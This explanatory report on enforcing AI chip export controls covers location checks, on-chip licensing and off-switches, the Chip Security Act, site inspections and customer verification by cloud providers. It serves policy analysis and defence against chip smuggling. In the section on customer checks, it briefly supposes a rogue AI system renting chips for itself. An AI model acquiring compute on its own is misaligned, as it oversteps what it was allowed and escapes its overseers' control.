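Honest chips will sometimes reply too late. Rajaraman and colleagues set their time limit so that one honest reply in 1,000 would miss it. Suppose landmarks check 100,000 honest chips every hour with this failure rate. They would record about 100 late replies an hour, or 2,400 a day. How many chips the regulator would wrongly suspect depends on how many failures it requires before flagging one:

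| Rule for flagging a chip | Honest chips flagged over 1,000 hourly checks (six weeks) | When a chip that always fails is flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One late reply | About 63,000 | First check |
| Two late replies in a row | About 100 | Second check |
| Nine late replies in the last 1,000 | About 0.1 | Ninth check |

Rajaraman and colleagues propose the rule of nine, which would almost eliminate false alarms while delaying the detection of a chip that always fails by only a few hours. The rule is weaker against a chip that is relayed over a short distance and fails only occasionally. In their test with simulated replies, it flagged 14 of 20 chips relayed from 50 km away and all 20 from 100 km.

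These figures assume that failures are independent, which is often untrue of chips in the same building. A cut cable could make all 4,000 chips in the Malaysian data center miss nine checks in one night. The regulator would therefore have to treat a simultaneous failure as one event and ask the operator about it, although a smuggler might also blame a cut cable.

False alarms matter more if a failed check has automatic consequences. In an earlier design called PowerCATS, a chip that fails a check loses the key it needs to start up again. When Rajaraman and colleagues applied that rule to their simulated replies, it permanently disabled 11 of 20 honest chips within 1,000 checks. Their own design suspends a chip only until its next successful check.

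## What would on-chip licensing add?

A location check gives a regulator information but no control. A chip that fails the check in Shanghai still works there, and a smuggler can avoid the check by disconnecting the chip. On-chip licensing makes a chip depend on a permission that expires, after which a disconnected chip stops working or becomes nearly useless, even if nobody knows where it is. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 policy paper, proposes this kind of licensing as a supplement to export controls. It concedes that firmware would not give perfect security, but says it should reduce the number of smuggled chips that work.

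The permission has to expire because a regulator cannot count on delivering a command to stop. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, point out that owners control what information reaches their chips and could block the command. The regulator can therefore reliably stop a chip only by withholding a renewal that the chip needs.

An export licence is legal permission from BIS to ship a chip, while an on-chip licence is a small digital file that the chip reads. A government could link the two by renewing the file only while the owner keeps to the terms of the export licence.

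### How a chip checks its licence

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version that needs only new firmware. An authority, such as a regulator, signs a file containing one chip's identity number, a licence number and the number of clock cycles the chip may run. (A clock cycle is the basic tick that times a processor's work.) Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 2 billion cycles a second would use up in just under six days.

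The file can arrive by email or through a web portal, so the chip does not need an internet connection, which is why researchers call the method offline licensing. Some of Nvidia's software customers already do something similar. If their licence server has no link to Nvidia's portal, they download the licences and upload them by hand, according to Nvidia's documentation.

When a chip with Petrie's firmware starts up, it goes through these steps:

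1. It looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the licence carries its own identity number, that the licence number is higher than any it has accepted before, and that the authority's signature is genuine.
3. It records the licence number, so that the same file cannot work twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and does no further computing.

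The chip needs only the authority's public key to check the signature. That key is not secret, and someone who opens the chip and reads it still cannot forge a licence.

Owners can load several licences in advance to avoid interruptions, but they could also stockpile them in case the authority stops issuing more. Petrie proposes that, before granting new licences, the authority ask for an attestation that the chip has used its old ones.

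The record of used licences also needs protection, because an attacker who could restore an earlier version of the memory could reuse one licence forever. Petrie suggests keeping the record in eFuses, tiny connections that a chip can burn out but never repair. A chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If it has 100, uses one per licence and works for five years, each licence has to last 18 days on average. Restarts use up the fuses faster, because the chip loses any unused allowance when it powers down. Longer licences would save fuses but let a smuggled chip run for longer after its last renewal.

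Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number each time it starts and send it to the authority for signing. An old licence would then fail, just as an old reply does in a location check, and the chip would need no permanent record. But every restart would require an exchange with the authority.

### What to count and what to switch off

Clock cycles show how long a chip has run, but not what it did. O'Gara and colleagues list other quantities a meter could count, such as arithmetic operations, energy, and data sent to memory or to other chips. Metering traffic between chips would target training runs that use many chips and could leave small jobs unaffected. Petrie prefers clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and the aim is only to turn chips on or off.

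The H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. But Ansari considers them the weakest type of meter against an owner determined to evade metering, because engineers designed them for debugging and firmware can access them. One defence is to compare several meters and cancel the remaining allowance if their readings differ.

When a licence runs out, Petrie's chip halts completely. Researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, described a milder version in 2024, in which the chip falls back to 1% of its performance. A smuggled cluster of 4,000 chips would then have the computing power of 40. An honest owner whose renewal was late would still have machines that respond.

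RAND's researchers compared their scheme to Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock some functions of their chips. So chips in ordinary business use can already check licences. But Intel's customers have far less reason to break the lock than a smuggler with a cluster of banned chips.

### From a firmware update to a sealed enclosure

The proposals differ mainly in how they protect the lock. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the US think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes a "security module" on every high-performance data-center chip. The module would let the chip run only with up-to-date firmware and, where the rules require one, a current "operating license". Owners would therefore have to install each fix the chipmaker released.

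CNAS found that AI chips already had some of the necessary parts, but that their makers had not designed them to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access. It recommended that exported chips get licensing firmware first, then hardware that shows signs of tampering, and eventually hardware that resists it. It also recommended a way to track who owns each chip, and inspections where necessary.

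Petrie's design would supply the early firmware. The design needs a chip that verifies its firmware, blocks a return to older versions and has some memory that attackers cannot easily change. Nvidia's public description of the H100 implies that the chip has all three, although Petrie could not tell how much of the protected memory was free.

Nvidia could load the firmware onto new chips at the factory, but the owners of chips already in use would have to install it themselves. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. These incentives would work on owners who buy openly, but someone running smuggled chips would keep the old firmware, so the scheme would do little about chips already in China.

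Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), which Petrie and colleagues developed for the British research agency ARIA, are much more ambitious. A second processor, called the guarantee processor, would have access to all data passing in or out of the accelerator. A sealed enclosure would hold both. If someone tried to open it, the enclosure would erase the secret keys and could also permanently disable the accelerator by blowing microscopic fuses.

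A simple licence allows all work or none, but a guarantee processor could apply rules to particular kinds of work. For example, it could add up the computation that went into a model, pass the total from chip to chip in signed receipts, and block a training run that exceeded a limit. Authorities could change the rules through firmware updates, and a chip whose owner missed an update would stop working. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think the most distinctive advantages are in agreements between states, where there may be no outside inspector that everyone trusts.

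*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains why the enclosure matters so much for licensing. An enclosure that shows traces of tampering is enough for checking what a chip did in the past. But a licence is meant to control what the chip does in the future, and an owner who no longer cares about being caught could break in openly and keep using it. Only an enclosure that disables the chip when someone breaks in prevents this.

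They also compare ways of adding a guarantee processor. Building it into the accelerator would be the most secure option, but would require the chip designer's help and a new generation of chips. A modified network card could work on existing servers with less help from the designer, though an attacker could separate it from the accelerator more easily. Firmware on existing parts would be quicker, but only the manufacturer can sign it. Outsiders could write software for the server's CPU on their own, but an owner could easily replace it. Ansari adds that nobody has published how much a guarantee processor would slow the chip down by handling all its traffic.

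*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes spreading the lock across the whole chip. Thousands of small circuits would each check licences independently and control an essential function, such as addition or data routing. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the functions they control. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use fewer than 400 million, which is less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

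Petrie would mix several kinds of circuit on one chip in case one kind had a flaw. One kind would work even if somebody broke the cryptography. Each circuit of this kind would share 10,000 secret bits with the authority. It would choose 50 of them at random each time and accept a licence only if the licence contained those 50. After 100 licences over five years, an eavesdropper would know at most half the secret and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50 bits. Trying all 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possibilities at one per second would take about a year.

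| Design | What shipping chips already have | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware licence | On the H100: firmware verification, protection against old versions, some protected memory | Licensing firmware; strong protection against physical attack |
| Security module | Some of the module's functions | Hardening against an owner with laboratory tools |
| FlexHEG | Parts that might serve as a makeshift guarantee processor, such as network cards | A purpose-built guarantee processor and a tamper-responsive enclosure |
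| Embedded off-switches | Nothing specific, though the circuits use standard components | The circuits themselves, which require a new chip design |

### The licensee and the tenant

None of these designs would identify the tenant in the Malaysian example. Petrie's licence specifies a chip but contains no information about its user. The authority could ask applicants about the chip's owner, purpose and location, but it would have to check their answers by other means. Once the Malaysian operator had its licences, the chips would work the same for every customer, including the Chinese-owned company at the end of the chain.

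Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that even FlexHEG, a more elaborate hardware design, cannot verify who really benefits from a workload. It could reveal more about the workload's purpose, but only where permitted and forbidden uses involve different computations. It might therefore help distinguish a recommender system, which the November rule exempts, from a language model, but it could not show that the tenant's parent company is in China.

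Licensing could still strengthen customer verification by giving operators a reason to cooperate. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an authority could renew licences only after auditors had received evidence of how the owner was using the chips. The authority could also require a list of tenants before renewal. An operator that refused would lose the use of its chips, wherever they were, when the current licences ran out. But an operator that the Singapore firm had deceived would repeat the false information in its report.

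If the authority did discover the sublease, it would have difficulty using licences to cut off only the tenant, because they apply to chips rather than customers. Suppose the tenant was using 758 of the 4,000 H200s. Cutting off those 758 would achieve little if the operator could move the tenant to the other 3,242, while cutting off all 4,000 would also cut off every other customer. An honest operator could simply close the tenant's account, which requires no special hardware, so the licence is useful mainly when an operator refuses to do so.

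### Who holds the switch?

Whoever issues the licences could shut down data centers in other countries. Ansari sees this as the main objection to remote shut-off and expects many states to find such leverage unacceptable. Petrie would let chipmakers distribute the licence files but not decide who gets them, because they might grant licences too readily to avoid bad publicity. For US export controls, the obvious issuer is the US government. A foreign buyer would then have to trust it to keep renewing the licences, even during a trade dispute.

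Petrie and colleagues propose sharing the power among several governments, but whom this protects depends on how many signatures a chip requires. Suppose three governments each hold a key. If the chip needs only one signature, it keeps working unless all three governments refuse. This protects the buyer, but a thief needs to steal only one key. If the chip needs all three signatures, one stolen key is useless, but any one government can shut the chip down. Requiring two of the three reduces both risks. It would also let two governments license a chip against the wishes of the third, which the United States might not accept for its own export controls. Ansari notes that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

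Petrie and colleagues also suggest a minimum set of uses that no authority can take away, which they compare to a bill of rights. A chip without a licence could still run in a small cluster or do work that the authorities had already approved as safe. But owners would have little reason to install updates that narrowed this minimum, so designers could not reliably close a loophole later. If the authorities permanently approved a model and later found it dangerous, they could not withdraw the approval.

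An outsider could attack the switch too. Petrie's off-switch paper considers three cases: a thief who steals the authority's key can issue unlimited licences, an attacker who destroys every copy of the key disables the chips permanently, and a network failure stops the chips once their licences run out. The proposed defences include backups in several places, requiring several parties to cooperate to use the key, and different keys for different batches of chips. Licences that last for days would give operators time to restore a connection or bring in new licences on a storage device, but longer licences would also give smugglers more time to use stolen chips.

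Buyers might also suspect that a chip with a lock contains a hidden back door. CNAS replies that licensing does not require secret monitoring. The FlexHEG proposal would make the whole design public. Since publication alone would not prove that the factory had followed the design, experts from other countries would also take sample components apart to compare them with it. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) found that no single technique gives sufficient protection against tampering during manufacture, and recommends combining several. Petrie concedes that the embedded off-switches would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, which could worry operators who isolate their data centers to prevent leaks.

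Buyers might also object to a lock that an authority could use to halt their own research, even if they would accept one that only stops thieves. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes offline licensing in a proposed "Compute Pause Button" that would halt the largest AI training runs worldwide.

Supporters hope to win over chipmakers with better access to foreign markets. CNAS proposed that the Commerce Department promise to relax some existing export controls, or not to extend controls to new countries, if companies built in agreed security features. In a follow-up report that December, CNAS (2024) suggested exempting exported hardware with such features from new restrictions. Such a deal would appeal to buyers who otherwise couldn't get the chips, but those who can already get them without a lock would gain only some insurance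 against future controls.

US lawmakers have been more cautious. The draft Chip Security Act does not require kill switches and leaves performance throttling to a later study, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

### How ready is it?

In April 2026, Ansari rated hardware mechanisms as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative". Ansari rated software-based location checks "near-term", and on-chip metering, hardware off-switches and remote slowdown "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari rated remote shut-off "speculative" on political grounds. Schemes in which several parties must approve a training run were also "speculative", because nobody has built a prototype and basic questions, such as who the parties would be, are still open.

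Petrie was more optimistic in 2024 and thought a firmware version might be ready within a year. The two differ partly because Petrie wanted to make evasion unreliable or expensive, while Ansari also considered what would withstand attack by a state. A firmware lock also depends on the chipmaker. Nobody else can sign the code, so outside researchers can publish a complete design and still be unable to run it on an H100.

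O'Gara and colleagues say research on licensing for AI chips is at an early stage. They ask how well existing secure-boot technology would resist tampering, and how an authority would manage licences for hundreds of thousands of chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart also expect most verification methods to need years of research, but they think engineers could design and test one form of FlexHEG in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible, though early versions might have weaker security and support only simple rules.

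rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* recommends that BIS consider staggered deadlines for the requirements, because location checks could start with little delay while other mechanisms may need years of work. Funders are still paying for basic development. Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offers a total of $2 million to $10 million for work that includes designs, prototypes, secure enclosures and attempts to break them.

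## What would the Chip Security Act require?

Congress is close to making checks on exported AI chips mandatory. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, to require some way of detecting whether chips sold abroad have ended up in China or another barred country. Regular inspections could be enough, so the chips themselves may not need any new technology.

### From a separate bill to the defense bill

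Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the Act in May 2025. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, were among the sponsors of a matching House bill, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The House text, Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave Commerce 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every covered chip before export. It would also have required licensed exporters to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or with the wrong user, or that someone had tampered with it.

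Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) would have attached the Act to that year's defense bill, but it did not become law. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Act 42–0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*.

Supporters then turned to the defense bill again. Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act every year for more than half a century, so a measure inside it has a much better chance of becoming law than one on its own. Huizenga rewrote the Chip Security Act as an amendment to the House's defense bill, dated June 28, 2026. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defense bill, as Cooper and Burke (2026) noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*.

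On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, agreed to add the Act and two other export-control bills to the final package. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. As of December 4, negotiators had not released the final text, which may differ from Huizenga's June amendment.

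### Four ways to comply

Under Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that anyone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism has to show reliably whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern". That means a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or another country that Commerce names. Despite the term, the mechanism need not be part of the chip. The amendment accepts four kinds:

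- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the end user's approved location;
- periodic statements from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another company that Commerce considers reliable, confirming that it can account for all the chips;
- ping-based location verification with landmark servers, using software or firmware;
- any other mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern.

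The "attestation" in the amendment is a promise by the company, not a chip's digital signature. To make it, a US company must certify that it continuously controls and operates the chips and handles their repair and disposal securely. This would suit large US cloud companies with their own data centers abroad, which would probably notice if a rack of servers disappeared. The Malaysian operator in the running example could make such a statement only if Commerce judged it reliable. The amendment does not specify how much control a foreign company would have to prove.

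Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it might accept a statement from a US cloud company in Ireland but demand pings and inspections from a new operator in Malaysia. So the Act would not guarantee that any chip responds to pings from a landmark, because Commerce could write a rule that doesn't require it.

The requirement covers data center AI chips and the computers that contain them. It excludes ordinary CPUs, network switches, and chips neither designed nor marketed for data centers.

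### Inspections and return requests

Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as established and highly effective, but intrusive and expensive. In their procedure, the operator submits its export licence, a list of serial numbers and a map of its racks. The inspector then visits and compares a random sample of chips with the list.

BIS's existing records show how many chips a company has received over time, but not how many it still has, and BIS's general record-keeping rules do not require companies to keep inventory logs. Data centers that BIS has approved in advance under its Validated End User scheme already have to keep such logs and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending that duty to others.

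A modest sample can reveal a large diversion. Suppose the Malaysian operator has sent 200 of its 4,000 chips (5%) to China. The chance that a random sample of 50 serial numbers includes at least one missing chip is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

If only 40 chips (1%) are missing, the chance falls to about 40%.

The calculation assumes that the inspector can recognise a fake. US prosecutors alleged in 2026 that three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro used non-working replicas with serial-number stickers to stand in for servers that had already gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check labels for tampering and make sure the machines run. A stronger test would have a powered-on chip sign a challenge in front of the inspector. The signature would identify the chip, and the inspector's presence would establish its location without any timing measurements.

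Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the Act mentions only "periodic" audits, which gives owners time to hide evidence before an auditor arrives. Owners with missing chips would be more likely to bring in borrowed chips or replicas. But "periodic" audits can include surprise visits, and the Commerce Department could require them.

Video inspections are cheaper but easier to fake, because AI can now generate a false live feed. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using fixed cameras authenticated by digital certificates, with each camera in view of another so that any tampering is visible. Where fixed cameras are impractical, an auditor could direct an employee around the building by video and ask for unpredictable actions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code.

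With random return requests, owners would send a chip to a US embassy or consulate within a day or two, so an inspector wouldn't have to travel to it. The deadline tests the chip's location, since a chip that was really in Shanghai would be hard to get to Kuala Lumpur in time. Avellar and Grunewald would have owners use an established courier such as FedEx or DHL, which makes it harder to send a chip secretly from somewhere else. BIS could lend the owner a replacement until it returned the original.

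Avellar and Grunewald expect return requests to cause little disruption, because data centers already swap out faulty chips. That is plausible if BIS requests only a few chips per site. But a sample of 50 from the Malaysian data center would be nearly three times the 18 chips it would normally replace in a year. The embassies would also need secure storage and trained staff, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk countries, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. The June amendment does not mention return requests or video, so Commerce would probably have to approve them under the provision for other mechanisms.

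### A year instead of 180 days

The June amendment gives Commerce about twice as much time to impose the first requirement as the 2025 bill did, and adds a study beforehand. All the deadlines run from the day the Act becomes law.

| Step | 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment | Latest date under the amendment if the Act becomes law on December 31, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on suitable mechanisms | None before the first requirement | 210 days | July 29, 2027 |
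| Proposed rule | Not specified | 270 days | September 27, 2027 |
| First requirement in force | 180 days | One year, with a final rule | December 31, 2027 |
| First review of possible improvements | One year | Two years, then yearly for three more years | December 31, 2028 |
| Improvements from that review become compulsory | Up to two years after the review | Up to two years after the review, if Commerce chooses | December 31, 2030 |

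Commerce would have only 95 days between the deadlines for the proposed and final rules. In that time it would have to consider public comments and decide how companies can comply in countries that restrict sending data abroad.

The first requirement can rely only on techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law. Stronger mechanisms that researchers are still developing, such as sealed enclosures and off-switch circuits, would have to wait for the later reviews. Under the amendment, Commerce "may" require any improvement it judges appropriate, which the 2025 bill obliged it to do. Rehman points out that improvements could take about four years to become compulsory, and urges Commerce to move well ahead of its deadlines.

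The Act also became weaker between March and June 2026. The committee's version, which Rehman quotes, required Commerce's final rule to include a duty to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a destination of concern. The June amendment makes this duty optional. Without it, chips could stop responding to their landmark and BIS might never find out.

### No required kill switch

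The amendment would not require Commerce to mandate kill switches, geofences (which stop a chip from working outside a permitted area), or location checks that need hardware changes. The Act would therefore not compel anyone to adopt on-chip licensing. But it would not forbid any of these measures, and it would leave Commerce's other export-control powers intact.

The 2025 bill would have required Commerce to study how to change the way illegally acquired chips work and how to verify what chips compute. The June amendment omits both topics, though Commerce could still study them under a general heading. Foster plans to go further by introducing a bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with the licence verified before the chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's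 Doubts* (2026).

The requirements would not apply to chips in the United States, so they would not cover a Chinese company that rented computing power from a data center in Texas. They also would not apply to manufacturers such as TSMC that make chips to other companies' designs. Commerce could waive the requirements in some circumstances if competition from foreign chips made them too great a burden.

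Chips already abroad are a larger gap. The main requirement applies when somebody exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so it would not cover a chip already installed in a foreign data center until the chip left the country or changed hands. It would do nothing about the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have reportedly taken into China.

### Is chip tracking feasible?

Huizenga argues that the Act would spread good security practices and encourage new technology. The advocacy group FDD Action urged the Foreign Affairs Committee to support it as critical, bipartisan legislation (*Action Alert*, 2026). Faisal reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, says "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". The June amendment would require less, because chips in a data center that passed its inspections might not need tags.

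The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) and another trade group, TechNet, asked the committee in July 2025 to reconsider the tracking requirements. The groups called the requirements "burdensome" and wanted a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation, according to Transformer. The following March, the SIA called the requirements "new", "untested" and "potentially infeasible".

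These objections applied better to the 2025 bill, which required location verification within 180 days. The June amendment includes a feasibility study, and companies have long inspected one another's warehouses. It is still fair to call ping-based checks untested at scale, since the known H100 prototype was rudimentary, but the claim that they are infeasible is harder to defend. Some critics argued in 2025 that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years, but James Petrie, who designed several of the licensing schemes, told Transformer that Nvidia's documents show its chips already contain the necessary key.

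Nvidia's private view seems to have been more relaxed than the SIA's. Foster says its representatives answered his technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account, Newsroom America reports.

Nvidia has changed its public position on smuggling more clearly than its position on the Act. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On December 3, 2026, he told senators that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he promoted Fleet Intelligence and said that no company could stop smuggling on its own, but did not mention the Act.

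Nvidia is introducing some of the checks on its own. Besides requiring foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence, it will send inspectors to customers' sites, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026). The inspectors would work for Nvidia, which profits from the sales, so their findings would carry less weight than those of BIS or an independent auditor.

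Companies that sell chip-security technology also have a financial interest in the outcome, because a legal requirement could bring them new customers. Engineers from two such companies, Caspia and Rambus, have discussed how location checks might work. The companies' financial interest is a good reason to test their products independently. But Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence for free, and if Commerce accepted it, demand for alternatives would be lower.

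### Backdoors and market share

The tracking proposal appears to have worried Chinese authorities, who questioned Nvidia in 2025 about the security of its chips, according to Transformer. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to get in) and that adding either would be a mistake.

A location check works without giving the landmark access to the customer's data or control over the chip. Still, a buyer who cannot inspect the firmware has to trust the chipmaker about what else the firmware does, and attackers can probe any function that responds to outside messages. The June amendment partly addresses this concern. It does not direct Commerce to require anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity, and it directs the department to prioritize confidentiality and security when developing stronger mechanisms.

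In July 2026, Beijing also denounced the plan to put all three export-control bills into the defense bill, calling it a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A government whose companies use smuggled chips would have reason to oppose location checks even if it trusted the firmware.

American opponents worry more about sales. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Tiahrt argued for leaving the chip measures out of the defense bill to avoid harming the AI chip industry. Opponents fear that foreign buyers will see tracked chips as a surveillance risk and turn to suppliers such as China's Huawei. Transformer reports that Nvidia is also concerned about losing buyers' trust. Their suspicion could hurt sales even if it is unjustified.

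Buyers can switch only if they have another supplier, and Transformer judged in 2025 that Huawei was still far behind US companies in both quality and scale. Sales to China are a small part of the dispute because Nvidia has already told investors to expect no revenue there, though it still sells some less advanced chips. The Act would mainly affect buyers in other countries, including US allies with no history of smuggling.

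Commerce could limit the damage by requiring less of trusted companies. The amendment also directs Commerce to consider looser export limits for countries whose chips carry the required mechanisms, much as CNAS proposed for chips with built-in security features.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, told Transformer in 2025 that location checks only make sense while the US government wants to restrict China's access to chips, and that this might not last. BIS did relax its policy on the H200 in January 2026. But Congress is now moving toward tighter restrictions, and a ban on Blackwell sales would give smugglers more reason to divert those chips and BIS more reason to track them.

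### The end-user record

Commerce could also keep a record of each covered chip's location and "current end-user". This could serve as the chip registry that location checks and return requests need. The 2025 bill allowed this too, but only licensed exporters had to supply the information. Under the June amendment, Commerce could demand it from anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution, export or licensed transfer. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future treaty on AI.

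The amendment does not define "end-user", so it is unclear whether tenants would be included. The provision on audits refers to the end user's approved destination for the chip, which suggests that the end user is the company that receives the hardware. On that reading, the record for the Malaysian example would name only the operator.

If "end-user" instead means whoever computes with the chips, Commerce could ask the operator for its tenants' names, since the operator is responsible for the chips' physical security. The operator would name the Singapore firm. But the Singapore firm does not make, sell, guard or ship any chips, so this power might not let Commerce make it name its own customer. Tenants can also change from day to day, and the amendment does not say how often anyone would have to update the record.

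The main requirement would not expose the sublease either, because the chips never left Malaysia. *UNANIMOUS*, published by Bill Huizenga's office after the March vote, described the bill as a way to stop smuggling to unauthorized countries and end users. But the June amendment requires mechanisms to detect diversion only to countries of concern, and it drops the 2025 bill's requirement to report chips that had gone to the wrong user. Commerce's initial study would have to look for ways to detect illegal access as well as diversion, but the rule that followed would not have to cover illegal access.

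At the December 3 hearing, Scott called it unacceptable that Chinese developers were reportedly using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Of the three bills he endorsed that day, only the AI Overwatch Act addresses remote access. BIS's November rule already restricts remote access, but a company can follow that rule only if it knows who its customers are.

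## How does a cloud provider find out who its customer is?

Cloud providers already collect a lot of information about large customers, mainly to make sure they get paid. Customer verification would require them to check it. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim proposed adapting banks' customer checks to AI computing. They preferred this to a complete ban on Chinese access to cloud chips, partly because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a seller can't take back an exported chip.

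### A large order

Suppose the Singapore firm in the running example asks to rent all 4,000 of the Malaysian operator's H200s for 90 days. Egan and Heim point out that customers have to request thousands of GPUs in advance, and that contracts worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team. The operator therefore has time to question the firm before giving it access to any chips.

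The provider first checks that the customer's firm exists. Egan and Heim's list of documents includes proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number, the articles of association, and the names of directors and senior managers. The provider compares these with government registries. Requiring customers to be real legal entities would also make it harder for a rogue AI system to rent chips for itself, a possibility Egan and Heim raise in a footnote.

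The operator then looks for the beneficial owners and records their names, aliases, birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and identity-document numbers. Egan and Heim take their definition of a beneficial owner from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, which includes anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or owns at least 25% of it. If five investors hold 20% each, none reaches 25%, and the operator has to work out who controls the company. The November export rule depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, so the operator also needs to know about any companies between the two.

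Next, the operator searches restricted-party lists for all these names. Avellar and Grunewald suggest five such lists for chip exporters, including the Treasury's sanctions lists and BIS's Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive US technology. Commercial platforms can automate the search and trace links between companies, but a platform with old or incomplete data may miss a well-hidden owner.

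A company founded last month probably won't be on any list. Egan and Heim therefore add looser warning signs, such as directors who work with research institutions in a country of concern, internet addresses in that country, or large flows of data to or from it. A firm whose source of money is unclear might have to explain it or lose access. None of these signs is conclusive, since an employee of a genuine Singaporean company may log in from Shanghai on a business trip, and a Chinese company can hide its location with a VPN.

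The firm also declares what it wants the chips for. Avellar and Grunewald would have an accredited auditor with local expertise compare the declaration with business registries, annual reports and financial statements. Unusually heavy computing by a biology laboratory, for example, could be a reason to investigate. They rate this check's effectiveness as low, because a sophisticated buyer can set up or acquire a company whose business justifies the order. A firm that calls itself an AI developer can justify almost any number of chips.

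### Records, reports and refusals

Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the provider would keep a record of each large order it accepted or refused. It would also report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government.

A year later, Heim and colleagues, including Egan, proposed a broader role for providers in regulating AI. Providers would protect customers' models from theft, keep records, verify what customers told them, and enforce rules by restricting access. In many cases they would hold the records and release them only when the law required, for example under a warrant or after finding a violation. They might have to report large training runs in advance.

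A provider can close an account, reduce the number of chips a customer can use, or pause access during an investigation. It can't block one particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues also propose letting customers appeal, which matters because a mistaken refusal could stop a company's work.

### Which customers get the full check?

Applying all these checks to every student who rents a GPU would be wasteful. Egan and Heim would limit them to customers above a threshold of total computing, initially the amount used to train models such as GPT-4. Providers can estimate the total from their bills. Avellar and Grunewald give this formula:

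operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

An H200 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. With the 34% utilisation that Heim and colleagues assume in a similar estimate, the Singapore firm's order comes to:

990 × 10¹² × 0.34 × 7,776,000 × 4,000 ≈ 1.05 × 10²⁵

That is about a tenth of 10²⁶, the level at which a 2023 executive order required reports on training runs. President Trump has since revoked that order. The 4,000 chips would take more than two years to reach 10²⁶, but they are five times the threshold in BIS's November rule, which measures the capacity a customer can use at one time, however briefly. A provider that thoroughly checked only customers with the largest training runs would miss others covered by the export rule.

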